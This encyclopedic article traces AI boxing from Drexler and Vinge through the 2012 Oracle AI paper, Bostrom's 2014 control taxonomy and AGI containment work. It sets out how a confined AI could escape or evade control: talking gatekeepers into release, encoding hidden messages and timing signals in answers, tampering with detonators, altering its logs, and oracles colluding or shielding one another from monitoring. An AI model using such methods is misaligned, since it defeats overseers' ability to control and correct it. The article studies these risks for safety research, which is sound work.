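# Physical capability control: the 2012 Oracle AI paper's term for confining an AI's hardware

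## Oracle AI and the idea of locking up an AI, before 2012

Physical capability control means measures that stop an artificial intelligence (AI) from affecting the world through its hardware, such as sealing the computer in a bunker or giving the AI no robotic arms. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, three researchers at the University of Oxford, used the term in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) as one heading in a classification of ways to control an AI. The paper is about the Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions.

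The idea of locking up an AI is older than the term "physical capability control." It is informally called boxing, which means keeping an AI isolated from the outside world except through channels that its keepers choose. Discussions of boxing usually concern a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, describes superintelligence more briefly as intelligence far above human levels. People who wrote about boxing before 2012 had no such machine to study, so they relied on analogies, arguments, and a role-playing game that one of them played five times.

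### Why an AI that only answers questions looked safer

The case for confining an AI starts from the worry that it might pursue goals people didn't intend. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), a survey of proposals, the University of Louisville computer scientist Yampolskiy imagines a superintelligent machine ordered to make all people happy. The machine could kill everyone, since no unhappy person would then remain, or it could have surgeons fix a permanent smile on every face. Any human would understand what the order meant, but a machine that pursues the literal wording might not, and greater intelligence would only make it more effective at carrying out that wording. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom began from the same concern, and added that a general solution had turned out to be considerably harder than expected.

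An Oracle AI only answers questions, which doesn't solve the problem of giving an AI the right goals but does limit how it can act on flawed ones. It can only describe a plan, and a person decides whether to act on it, whereas an AI in charge of factories or robots carries out its own plans. The people confining an Oracle AI can also leave out a lot of equipment with little loss of usefulness, because it doesn't need arms, vehicles or a workshop to answer questions.

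Bostrom mentioned the idea of an oracle in 2008. Yampolskiy points out that the idea covers a wide range of machines, from a system that answers any question to one that replies only "yes", "no" or "unknown" to questions in one field. Narrower answers leave an AI less room to slip something in, but they also tell its owners less. Supporters also hoped to ask an Oracle AI how to build an unrestricted superintelligence that would be safe.

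An AI that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. If it had aims of its own, it could word its answers to suit them. In computer security, this kind of attack is called social engineering, which means getting people to do what one wants by persuasion or deceit. For example, a thief might phone an employee and ask for the password instead of breaking the encryption. An AI that can't act physically could similarly persuade or deceive its readers into acting for it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom therefore claimed only that an Oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted one, and said it was still potentially dangerous.

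### Sealed hardware, from 1986

Histories of AI boxing tend to begin with Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology. Yampolskiy credits Drexler with suggesting that people could confine machines smarter than themselves and safely use their output. This credit needs some care, because the famous sealed containers in *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986) hold assemblers rather than an AI. Assemblers are hypothetical molecular machines that would build objects atom by atom. Some could copy themselves, and Drexler feared that an escaped strain might reduce the living world to dust within days.

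Drexler proposed a sealed laboratory about the size of a thumb. The work space at its centre is no wider than a human hair. It is surrounded by sensors, a strong shell, a demolition charge, a much thicker shell of diamond composite and more sensors. Any attempt to break in or out sets off the charge, which heats the contents beyond the melting point of every known substance. Users outside steer the work through a computer and see the results on a screen. They can then take a design to public review, and no one manufactures it in the open until the review is over.

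Drexler also noticed that the wires were a weak point in the wall, since a replicator might eat its way out along one. He proposed making each wire from the most conductive material available, so that any substitute would be detectable as a rise in electrical resistance.

This has the same structure as an Oracle AI: the dangerous thing stays inside, and people inspect the information that comes out before they use it. But Drexler was confident in the container because it would hold simple replicators, which have no intelligence and are not designed to escape. Containing them, he wrote, "seems no great challenge". For thinking machines, Drexler recommended other safeguards in the same chapter, including building them from redundant parts with different designs, having them check one another, and finding ways to make them law-abiding. He also warned that no fixed wall would withstand organised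 malice on a large scale. The powerful AI described in the book is also far from an oracle. Drexler called it a "genie machine", a system with command of energy, materials and assemblers that produces whatever its owner asks for.

The link between Drexler and locked-up AI probably owes much to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In a 1993 passage quoted in *satchlj's shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Vinge reported Drexler's opinion that people could confine superhuman devices and safely examine their results. Vinge disagreed and called confinement "intrinsically impractical".

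Vinge makes his argument by asking the reader to imagine being the AI. You are locked in your house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, you could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free. A year of thought inside the house would take about 32 seconds outside, so you could spend a decade wording a reply while your masters waited a little over five minutes. Vinge regarded speed alone as the weak form of superhuman intelligence, and expected the strong form to be harder to confine.

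In this argument, the prisoner gets out because the masters want advice and act on it, so better locks would not have helped them. The argument assumes that the prisoner knows enough about the outside world to plan an escape, and that the masters let the prisoner think at full speed. The masters could change both conditions, and Chalmers later proposed doing so.

### Testing the gatekeeper

Many people doubted that a boxed AI could persuade someone to release it just by talking. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expected persuasion to work, turned the disagreement into a game called the AI-box experiment. One player plays the boxed AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who can release it. They converse by text for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the AI player pays the gatekeeper a sum agreed in advance.

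Yudkowsky played the AI in both 2002 games. The gatekeepers were Nathan Russell in March, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean in July, with $20 at stake. Both let the AI out. Yudkowsky then played three more games for stakes that ran into the thousands of dollars, winning one and losing two. In total, the AI was released in three of five games, which is the figure Yampolskiy gives.

The first two games had no fixed rules apart from secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol after the second, and reported having followed the AI player's half of it voluntarily in both. Several of the rules bear on what the results mean:

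- The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and willingly. A trick does not count, and neither does persuading the gatekeeper to accept blueprints or a restricted internet connection that a real AI could use to escape.
- The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or for none, but must keep talking.
- The gatekeeper alone decides. Yudkowsky remarked that under lax security a real AI might win over a night janitor with a mobile phone, and excluded that case.
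- Afterwards neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

The game therefore tests only the gatekeeper, with the hardware assumed to be perfect. The rules favour the gatekeeper in one respect, because a real AI could also use bribes and tricks and exploit careless staff. The AI is also played by a human, and if a human can sometimes talk a determined opponent into opening the box, a much more capable mind should do at least as well. This is the sense in which Yampolskiy credits Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to discredit the AI box.

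Other features, by contrast, make the AI's release more likely in the experiment than in reality. The gatekeeper risks only ten or twenty dollars, while someone guarding a real superintelligence might lose everything by releasing it. Real keepers could also end the conversation, take time to think and ask colleagues. The protocol lets a gatekeeper request a week's reflection, but the AI player may announce that the week has passed, and the gatekeeper may not consult friends in real life.

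Nobody can settle how much these differences matter, because the secrecy rule keeps the transcripts private. Yudkowsky wanted the secrecy so that doubters could not read the winning argument and declare that it would never have worked on them. Without transcripts, outsiders also cannot tell whether a real AI could use the same argument. A gatekeeper might have yielded to a threat inside the story, to fatigue, or to the thought that a surprising result would make people take the danger seriously, a motive that would not exist with a real AI in the box. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, train gatekeepers against whatever worked, or repeat the test. The sample was also small, and it was unusual because Yudkowsky chose the opponents, at first only people who favoured boxing and said they could not imagine giving in.

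Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They refute the claim that no argument could persuade a resolute person to open the box, but they don't show how often trained staff would do so. In games between other players, each side has sometimes won. The gatekeeper lost the game described in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the whole thing uninteresting. Another participant in the discussion of that game described a simple defence, which involved deciding beforehand to answer every offer with the same refusal and putting up with two hours of boredom.

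Yudkowsky also suggested variants closer to a real installation. In one, a committee has to agree before the AI is released. In another, a judge can award the AI a win if the gatekeeper accepts a harmful gift. The second variant is the better model of an Oracle AI, which gives answers regularly and may never need to ask for release if one of those answers achieves the same end.

### Sealing off information

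If the danger lies in what an AI can say to people, its keepers might try to ensure that it knows nothing about them. Chalmers developed this idea, which he called the "leakproof singularity", in a 2009 talk and a 2010 article. A singularity is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of systems builds a more capable successor. Chalmers wanted the early stages, and ideally the whole rise, to happen in a simulated world. A blog report of the talk, *The leakproof singularity* (2009), lists the maxims: create the AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills", give it no external input and go slowly. A red pill, an allusion to the film *The Matrix*, is anything inside the simulation that lets an inhabitant out.

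An AI confined to a simulation can act freely without touching anything real. Unlike a robot, it doesn't share space and energy with humans and can't injure them. Researchers could watch it in many environments and decide whether it was benign. If so, they could open the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later giving it a physical body. Otherwise, they could leave it isolated. Chalmers thought that deleting conscious systems would amount to genocide, but he saw no objection to slowing the simulation's clock, which would also remove the speed advantage that Vinge's prisoner relied on.

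Chalmers then argued against the strict form of the proposal. An AI that has no effect on humans is of no use to them, so they must at least be able to observe it, and observation already lets information out. The observers can also let the system itself out at any time by connecting it to the internet or giving it a body. An AI that knew about them could promise cures for disease, or work out from their psychology what would persuade them. Even without a conversation, an AI with access to human writings could model its observers and behave, inside its own world, in whatever way would make them release it.

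The keepers would therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well as out, and they could never do so completely, because the design of the simulated world contains hints about its designers. Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless", a phrase Yampolskiy quotes. He expected the method to fail for a full superintelligence, but thought it could allow time to observe the weaker systems that would come first and would almost certainly be safer than building them with bodies.

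That qualified conclusion seems sound, but it is hard to reconcile with the purpose of an Oracle AI. Someone who wants an AI to design a new cancer drug has to tell it about chemistry, medicine and the human body, and a good answer will change what people do. An AI that knows little is easier to confine, but it can give few useful answers. Anyone who builds an oracle therefore accepts that information has to pass in both directions, and must rely on secure hardware, scrutiny of the answers and whatever can be done about the AI's goals.

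### A rival vocabulary

Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the Singularity*, gave Chalmers's problem a more technical name, the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem". He defined it as the problem of holding an AI in an environment where it can exchange information with the outside only as its keepers have authorised. The term "confinement" comes from computer security, where Butler Lampson wrote in 1973 about confining a program so that it cannot pass on the data it handles. In security work, the restriction also covers covert channels, which are features of a machine that were not intended for communication but can carry a signal, such as the time a program takes to finish.

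This moved the discussion from whether a box could work to which channels it has and how to close them. Yampolskiy reviewed the existing solutions and their shortcomings, then proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He claimed only that the protocol might delay harmful effects while people benefited from the superintelligence.

The publisher dates Yampolskiy's article to January 2012 and lists "AI-Box", "Leakproof Singularity" and "Oracle AI" as keywords alongside the new term. Yampolskiy used one word for the whole task of containment. *Thinking Inside the Box*, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published in the journal *Minds and Machines* that June, put hardware security and information control under separate headings.

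## What the 2012 paper meant by physical capability control

In section 4 of *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom divide methods for controlling an AI into capability control, motivational control, and checks and balances. Capability control limits what an AI can do, regardless of its goals. It has a physical part, which concerns hardware, and an epistemic part, which concerns information.

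| Method | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capability control | Secures the AI's hardware and denies it physical tools | A sealed bunker |
| Epistemic capability control | Limits the information the AI receives, keeps or gives out | Erasing its memory between questions |
| Motivational control | Shapes what the AI wants | Training it to stay within set bounds |
| Checks and balances | Sets several parties to watch and restrain one another | Comparing the answers of separate AIs |

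These methods require different things of the people who use them. The strength of a concrete wall doesn't depend on the AI's goals, so its builders don't need to know them. Motivational control requires them to get the goals right, and the difficulty of doing that is what made an Oracle AI attractive. Checks and balances work only while the parties stay separate. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses present-day arrangements in which one AI model checks another, and identifies collusion between the two as the central failure.

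### The machine the authors had in mind

Physical confinement is only useful if the whole AI is inside the barrier, so Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed an AI that runs on a single, spatially limited substrate, such as a computer. They also assumed that people could easily switch it off and reset it, and that its background knowledge sat in a separate read-only store that people could attach or remove.

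The physical measures depend heavily on these assumptions. Sealing one room achieves little if the AI runs on thousands of machines in several countries or has copies elsewhere. Its owners will hesitate to switch it off if doing so wrecks expensive hardware.

The easiest way to give an Oracle AI the knowledge it needs is an internet connection, but that would breach its confinement. The read-only store, a disk holding a copy of the internet, supplies many of the same facts without connecting the AI to the outside. Since the AI can't write to the disk, it also can't leave notes there for itself to find after a reset.

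### Physical security

The first entry under the physical heading is "physical security". It covers familiar ways to isolate a machine: a Faraday cage, explosives on the hardware and a concrete bunker around the installation.

The bunker contains the hardware and keeps out intruders, who could free the AI by stealing the computer. The Faraday cage is a conducting enclosure that blocks radio signals. An AI with no antenna might still use its own wiring as a weak transmitter, because circuits emit radio waves when their current changes, and software influences when that happens. If everything else fails, the keepers can use the explosives to destroy the machine rather than let it out.

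Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered such measures reasonably easy to put in place. This seems right for the kind of machine they assumed. Engineers have long known how to build bunkers and radio shielding, and they can test much of the work without an AI, for instance by putting a transmitter inside the shielding and a receiver outside. But these tests only rule out the signals that the engineers thought to look for, and a superintelligence might know of others.

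### No manipulators

The second entry is "no manipulators". A manipulator is any device an AI could use to move or build things, such as a robotic arm, a vehicle or an automated factory.

An Oracle AI's owners would have reasons to make exceptions to the rule, even though the machine only answers questions. Suppose the AI designs a new material and technicians spend a week making each sample. Connecting the AI to an automated laboratory would cut the week to an hour, but it would also let the AI build things of its own choosing. The more useful its designs are, the more the owners would lose by waiting a week for each sample.

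Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also warned that an AI could use safeguards as tools. If a computer controlled a bunker's motorised doors, automatic guns and cameras, an AI that took over the computer would control them too. The three researchers concluded that inert precautions are better than clever ones, since a block of concrete, for example, has no software for an AI to take over.

Inert precautions such as concrete can't detect an unexpected attack and respond to it. The explosives also fit the rule badly, because they need a detonator and a person or machine to decide when to fire it. In Drexler's thumb-sized laboratory, sensors triggered the explosives, which suited a container for mindless replicators. A superintelligence, however, could target the sensors, the detonator and any human operator.

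### How the answers get past the walls

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought the physical measures necessary but not sufficient. An AI that can seize machinery directly has no need to persuade anyone, so scrutinizing its answers is pointless until it is physically confined. But even if the bunker, the cage and the ban on manipulators all work perfectly, the AI's answers still leave the box and people act on them, which makes the answers its obvious means of escape.

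This calculation, which is not from the 2012 paper, illustrates how much information an AI's restricted replies could carry. A free choice among *n* answers carries at most log₂(*n*) bits. If the AI may reply only "yes", "no" or "unknown", each reply carries up to log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits. A thousand such replies carry up to about 1,585 bits, which is 198 bytes, or roughly two sentences of plain text. If each reply is instead a number with about 1,000 possible values, a thousand replies carry up to about 1,246 bytes, or some 200 words. Either amount is enough for a password or a short set of instructions.

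These figures are upper limits. To reach them, the AI would have to choose every reply to encode the hidden message, regardless of the truth, and anyone who checked the answers would notice. An AI that wanted to seem honest could hide its message only in answers to questions that nobody could check. If these made up a tenth of the three-way questions, the message would shrink to about 20 bytes.

A covert channel such as timing would add to the total. If the AI could also choose among eight distinguishable delays before replying, each reply would carry another three bits, and a thousand three-way replies would carry about 573 bytes. The keepers could close this channel by releasing every answer on a fixed schedule.

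Much of this falls under epistemic capability control, the other half of the 2012 category, which can control what information the AI receives or what it remembers. The keepers can leave subjects out of the read-only store or raise the AI in a virtual world. They can also reset the AI between questions, which makes it harder for the AI to spread a message over a thousand replies because it forgets what it has already sent. It could still work out the same plan each time, and if the store contains its earlier answers, it could pick up where it left off.

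Another option is to restrict the form of the answers. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke later examined this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which describes a "low-bandwidth Oracle" that may choose only from a list of answers its users know or strongly suspect to be safe. The list could consist of every message shorter than the shortest one that might do harm.

Several answers may be dangerous together even if each is safe alone. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the users trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Unless they can verify and reward the first half before running the second Oracle, the two might collude to produce a 10-bit message that no one has judged safe. A single Oracle that cares about its rewards over many questions could also build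 such a message across its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore required that an Oracle care only about the reward for its next answer.

An answer can also do harm without containing a hidden message. Someone might ask how to make a virus more infectious and receive a correct reply. A single bit may be enough when the stakes are high. For example, a government that asks whether its neighbour is about to attack and is told "yes" may strike first. Some predictions are also self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention an Oracle whose forecast that a stock will rise leads investors to buy it. They consider such questions the worst to ask a low-bandwidth Oracle, because its answer would determine the outcome rather than describe it. Counting bits doesn't protect against these harms, because they depend on what people do with the answer.

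Armstrong (2013), in a companion paper on the risks of Oracle AIs, added that people might become dependent on the machine. This could happen even if the AI never deceived anyone. A company or ministry that has followed an Oracle's advice for ten years may no longer have staff who can tell when the advice is bad. Armstrong nevertheless called Oracle AIs "strictly safer than general AIs", a firmer judgement than the 2012 paper's "might be safer".

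### Keeping an AI in place through its goals

If the danger is that an AI chooses its answers to serve its own goals, an alternative is to change those goals. The 2012 paper includes several motivational methods that, like a bunker, are meant to keep the AI where it is.

A rule about location, such as an instruction to remain inside a particular building, differs from a wall because it works only if the AI interprets it as its makers intended. Software has no single obvious location, and an AI could obey the letter of the rule by staying put while it persuaded someone to build a second AI outside without that restriction.

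Another approach is to train the AI to stay within bounds by rewarding it when it does and correcting it when it doesn't. The trainers don't have to put the rule into words, but they can't be sure what the AI has learned. It may have learned to stay inside always, or only while people are watching. Both look the same during training, and the trainers can't safely test which is true by giving the AI a real chance to escape.

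The most unusual method is to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off. Armstrong (2010) worked it out in *Utility indifference*, a technical report that already cited the Oracle AI paper as forthcoming. The report opens with a person sitting in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of rebellion. An AI that cared about surviving would first deal with the explosives, the detonator or the person, which might be only slightly more difficult for a superintelligence.

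Armstrong's remedy assumes that the AI has a utility function, a rule that gives each possible course of the world a number, and that it acts to make the expected number as high as possible. It also assumes that people can alter this function, though they need not understand it. The explosives are wired to a chance event *X*, such as a quantum measurement, which will almost certainly set them off. Write *X* = 1 if they go off and *X* = 0 if they do not. For any given history up to that moment, let *U*₁ be the AI's average utility over the worlds in which they go off, and *U*₀ its average over the worlds in which they fail. The programmers then replace the original utility *u* with a new one, *v*:

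- in worlds where *X* = 1, *v* = *u* − *U*₁ + *U*₀;
- in all other worlds, *v* = *u*.

The correction raises the average for the worlds with an explosion to *U*₁ − *U*₁ + *U*₀, which is *U*₀, so the AI now values both outcomes equally.

Suppose, for example, that the AI expects a utility of 100 if the explosives fail and 0 if they work, and that they work 99 times in 100. Its expected utility is 1. Tampering with the detonator to cut the chance of an explosion to one half would raise that to 50, so the AI has a strong reason to tamper. After the correction, an explosion is also worth 100, so the expected utility is 100 whatever the chance of an explosion, and the AI gains nothing by tampering. Armstrong expected such an AI, if it did rebel, to leave the explosives alone, because a plan without that step is simpler and less likely to fail. The keepers could then still destroy it.

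Armstrong warned of several problems with the method. If the AI works out beforehand that the explosives are certain to go off, the correction involves dividing zero by zero, so a quantum measurement is preferable to an event that is merely unknown. People probably can't sort all possible worlds as the formula requires, and leaving the sorting to the AI could be dangerous. An AI that rewrites itself might also drop the correction if, for example, another agent had sworn to blow up every AI that had it.

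Under the formula, an indifferent AI has no reason to disarm the explosives, but it also has no reason to keep them working. It could cut the wires as a side effect of another plan, so the bunker and the guards still have to protect the detonator.

Armstrong and O'Rourke later described the counterfactual Oracle, a design that makes an Oracle similarly indifferent to its readers. Usually, the system shuts the Oracle down with zero reward before people read its answer. On rare occasions, which the Oracle can't predict, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. Since the Oracle can earn a reward only when no one reads its answer, it gains nothing by trying to manipulate a reader.

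They tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's actual profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6, and was predicted to earn 6, earned 7.8 instead. The network's error fell to zero for predictions nobody saw but stayed above zero for those people did see, because the network didn't account for the effect of its own predictions.

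The experiment shows how the design works and that it reduces accuracy, but such a simple network cannot manipulate anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. The design also works only for questions whose answers an automatic system can check later, and it fails if the Oracle can tamper with that system. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that the boxing was perfect, so even this safeguard against bad answers relies on secure hardware.

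### Whether confinement wrongs the AI

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that an AI might have moral status, meaning that its interests would count for its own sake, and that confining it might then wrong it. But they argued that confinement could still be the lesser evil, given what an unconfined superintelligence might do.

The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, list the 2012 paper among the few works on AI safety that raise the matter, usually briefly. They develop the objection through a thought experiment about Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. A fictional company holds Emma in a high-security research centre and in a series of virtual environments. Emma would prefer to leave, but security measures stop every attempt. They conclude that the company wrongs Emma, because confining an innocent human in this way would be wrong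 and Emma is innocent too.

Bradley and Saad also answer the claim that such treatment is the lesser evil. People have committed many atrocities against outsiders in the name of protecting their own group, so the claim deserves suspicion. A company that argues less scrupulous rivals would otherwise get there first is helping to create the race it uses as an excuse. Discussing the destruction of unwanted copies of Emma, they add that the company can hardly plead self-defence against a danger it knowingly created.

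The 2012 reply rests on the danger of the AI itself, so the point about rivals does not affect it. The point about self-defence does, if extended from destruction to confinement. Confinement may be better than release once a dangerous AI exists, but its makers could also have declined to build it. Bradley and Saad accept that the treatment might be justifiable in principle, but they claim that the people doing it must justify it, and that a brief appeal to the lesser evil is not enough.

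Bradley and Saad doubt that makers could avoid the problem by building a system like Emma to be content in its box. Emma's values come from a long period of training, so the makers would have to confine Emma while training it to be content, and Emma could not have consented beforehand. An AI designed to approve of its own captivity might also lack self-respect, or any real chance to reconsider its values.

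The seriousness of the wrong probably depends on the measure. An AI that has never had arms and doesn't want them may lose nothing by the rule against manipulators. A bunker matters more to an AI that wants to leave, as Emma does. Resets could be worse than either, since they erase memories and might, on some views of personal identity, end one mind and start another, and detonating the explosives would kill the AI.

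*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* notes that earlier work on AI welfare treats confinement as harmful on the face of it, although confinement is a standard tool of oversight. An AI that took this view seriously might try to shield other AIs from monitoring or shutdown. The paper adds that no one has established that the view has this effect on current models. If it did, it would weaken the checks and balances in the 2012 classification, which rely on one AI being willing to report another.

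## From physical capability control to physical containment, 2014 to 2021

Bostrom returned to the control of AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how machines might surpass people and what could go wrong. Chapter 9 sorts the methods of control under new headings. The measures earlier called "physical capability control" appear there as physical containment, one of two kinds of boxing.

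### The eight methods of 2014

The chapter treats control as a principal-agent problem, the economist's term for the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests. In a commentary published by the technology think tank IEET, the academic John Danaher gives the example of a buyer who hires an agent to look at houses. The agent can lie about how many houses they visited, and the buyer has no way of knowing. The developers of a superintelligence would be in the buyer's position, with an agent far cleverer than themselves. Bostrom argued that developers must put controls in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be too powerful to restrain.

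Bostrom divided the controls into capability control and motivation selection, which is the 2014 wording for what the 2012 paper called "motivational control". Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, quote most of the book's own summary of the methods. Capability control comprises:

- **Boxing**, which lets the AI affect the outside world "only through some restricted preapproved channel".
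- **Incentive methods**, which place the AI in surroundings where cooperation serves its own goals.
- **Stunting**, which limits the AI's mental abilities, for example with slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data.
- **Tripwires**, which test the AI, possibly without its knowledge, and shut it down at signs of danger.

Motivation selection also has four forms. In direct specification, programmers write down the AI's goals or rules. Danaher's next post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), illustrates this method's weakness with Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not let a human come to harm. A robot that took the law literally might obey it by putting everyone into a coma. Domesticity gives the AI modest ambitions, so that it wants to act only on a small scale and in a few ways. Indirect normativity gives the AI a procedure for working out what it should value,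 such as asking what people would want after long and careful thought. Augmentation starts with a mind that already has acceptable motives, such as a human one, and makes it more intelligent.

Danaher presents the oracle as the classic example of domesticity. The Oracle AI was the machine to be controlled in the 2012 paper, whose headings listed ways to do so, but in the 2014 scheme, giving an AI the final goal of answering questions correctly is itself a way to control it through its motives. Danaher points out that even this goal might lead an AI to acquire vast resources to be sure of its answers, so a domestic oracle could still need a box.

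Most of the 2012 methods have a recognisable place in the 2014 scheme, although one set divides in two and another fits only loosely:

| 2012 heading and method | Closest 2014 heading |
|---|---|
| Physical capability control: bunker, Faraday cage, no manipulators | Boxing (physical containment) |
| Epistemic capability control: restricted answers | Boxing (informational containment) |
| Epistemic capability control: withheld knowledge, erased memory | Stunting, with some informational containment |
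| Motivational control: training the AI to stay within bounds | Motivation selection (domesticity) |
| Checks and balances: separate AIs that restrain one another | Incentive methods (life among similarly powerful AIs) |

Tripwires have no counterpart among the four 2012 headings, though explosives on the hardware would need a trigger of some kind.

### Where the categories overlap

Danaher criticised the classification because its categories overlap. Restricting an AI's data counts as stunting, but it also resembles informational containment. Incentive methods are classed as capability control, but they work through the AI's goals, as motivation selection does.

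Bostrom's most detailed incentive scheme shows the second overlap. The AI's final goal is to receive reward tokens, which are secret strings of numbers. People create the tokens before they build the AI, store them securely, and destroy them if the AI tries to seize them. The first token gives the AI 99% of the utility it could ever have, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on.

Suppose the maximum utility is 100. The first token is then worth 99, and all later tokens together are worth 1. If the AI cooperates, Bostrom assumes that its risk of losing the next token is below 1%, so it can expect more than 99 in total. If it defects, the risk is at least 2%. Even if defection guaranteed every later token, the AI could expect at most 0.98 × 99 + 1, or 98.02, so it does better by cooperating.

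Bostrom doubted that the scheme would be safe. The AI might take dangerous precautions if it distrusted the people who held the tokens or feared that someone would replace them. Its owners might also be unable to tell whether its work was beneficial.

In an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, under the researcher Katja Grace's post *Superintelligence 13*, one participant suggested a way to keep the categories apart. Incentive methods, the participant argued, leave the AI's goal unchanged but change the world so that different actions achieve it. The distinction is real, but the token scheme doesn't fit it cleanly, because the scheme works only if the developers have first made the AI want tokens. It also relies on physical security, since it needs a store that the AI can't break into.

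### Physical containment

Danaher explains boxing by dividing an AI into sensors that take in information, a processor, and actuators that act on the world. Physical containment encloses the machine and restricts it to a chosen set of outputs. As in the 2012 Oracle AI paper, the keepers remove manipulators, such as the robotic arms Bostrom mentioned in Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us*. They also block radio signals from the circuits with shielding, which a reader's 2020 notes on the chapter describe as a metal mesh.

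Bostrom regarded physical containment as simple but had three reservations: the keepers may overlook a channel, the visible solidity of the box may give them a false sense of security, and containment makes the AI less useful, which its sponsors may not tolerate. The first two make each other worse, since people who trust the box have less reason to look for gaps in it.

Some readers thought Bostrom had overstated the difficulty of the problem. Grace quotes the reviewer Brian Clegg, who wanted more attention to ways of cutting the power manually, if necessary by shutting down the power station. This is the simplest form of physical control, and it would work against a machine that depends on a single power supply and whose owners notice the danger in time. It fails if the owners see no reason to act, and a capable AI would have a motive to keep them satisfied.

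The other kind of boxing, informational containment, restricts what information passes in and out. In its extreme form, the AI receives typed questions and may answer only "yes" or "no". Bostrom remained sceptical because people would still operate the channel. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* quotes the book: "Human beings are not secure systems". Keepers can combine both kinds of boxing, but Bostrom thought perfect isolation virtually impossible because any contact with a person compromises it.

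Kaindl and Ferdigg, who study how engineers specify what a system must do, were more optimistic about specifying capability control. They expected existing methods to be adequate for writing it as a set of constraints, and thought motivation selection would be much harder to specify. But even when a constraint is clear, such as "The machine must have no unplanned channels", engineers may not be able to confirm that the machine meets it, because they can check only for the channels they think of.

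### The evolved radio

A 2002 experiment gives some physical support to Bostrom's worry about overlooked channels. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. A computer program generated wiring patterns for ten transistors and built each one in real hardware by setting electronic switches. It then scored the results and bred new patterns from the better ones. The score rewarded a strong signal, a frequency close to 25,000 cycles per second, and steadiness over 20 samples, which covered only two thousandths of a second.

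Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits didn't oscillate steadily but still scored well, because they were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers that happened to be stable enough during the brief sampling period. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, so the hardware could act as a radio receiver even though nobody had designed it as one.

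The researchers found other accidental connections in the same project. Some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because current flowed through it to ground. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite filtering on the mains supply. A simulation that included all the stray electrical effects the researchers expected did not reproduce the oscillators, so an engineer who checked these circuits only in simulation would have missed whatever made them work.

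The experiment shows that hardware can have channels its designers did not plan, and that blind trial and error can find them. It is weaker evidence about an AI in a box, because the evolved circuits received signals but did not send messages, and the program could rewire the hardware, which ordinary software can't do to the chips it runs on. The circuits were also fragile, and the radio effect depended on computers that happened to be nearby. A shielded room would have blocked those signals, so the result also supports using the metal mesh.

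### From a box to a test container

Bostrom's chapter names the measures but leaves the engineering open. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, took it up as a problem in computer security, building on Yampolskiy's earlier work on confinement. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most mental tasks about as well as a person. Researchers would want to test such a system before using it, but the tests that show whether it is dangerous might themselves be dangerous. A container is the software around the AI that makes testing safe and the results trustworthy. It should:

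- prevent any input or output that the developers did not intend;
- protect logs and debugging information, so that researchers see what the AI actually computed;
- run reliable checks that stop the AI when something looks wrong, and keep it from removing or studying them;
- make tests repeatable, so that the same inputs give the same result;
- return the hardware to a clean state after each test;
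- keep separate experiments from communicating.

A bunker, a Faraday cage, and an air gap (physically disconnecting a computer from outside networks) help mainly with the first requirement. Babcock and colleagues wrote that an air gap alone is not enough because it doesn't protect the test data or hardware. An AI that could alter its own logs could look harmless to researchers even if the room were perfectly sealed, and they might then release it.

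No software available in 2016 met all six requirements, but the three researchers believed that existing tools and a few new parts would be enough to build a container. They proposed several dissimilar layers of protection, so that one fault would not defeat the whole system. Their follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), supports this caution by noting that every major software-isolation product they examined had revealed critical flaws within the previous two years. In it, they also expect an AGI to run on many connected computers in one data centre, which would be harder to secure than the single machine that the 2012 paper assumed.

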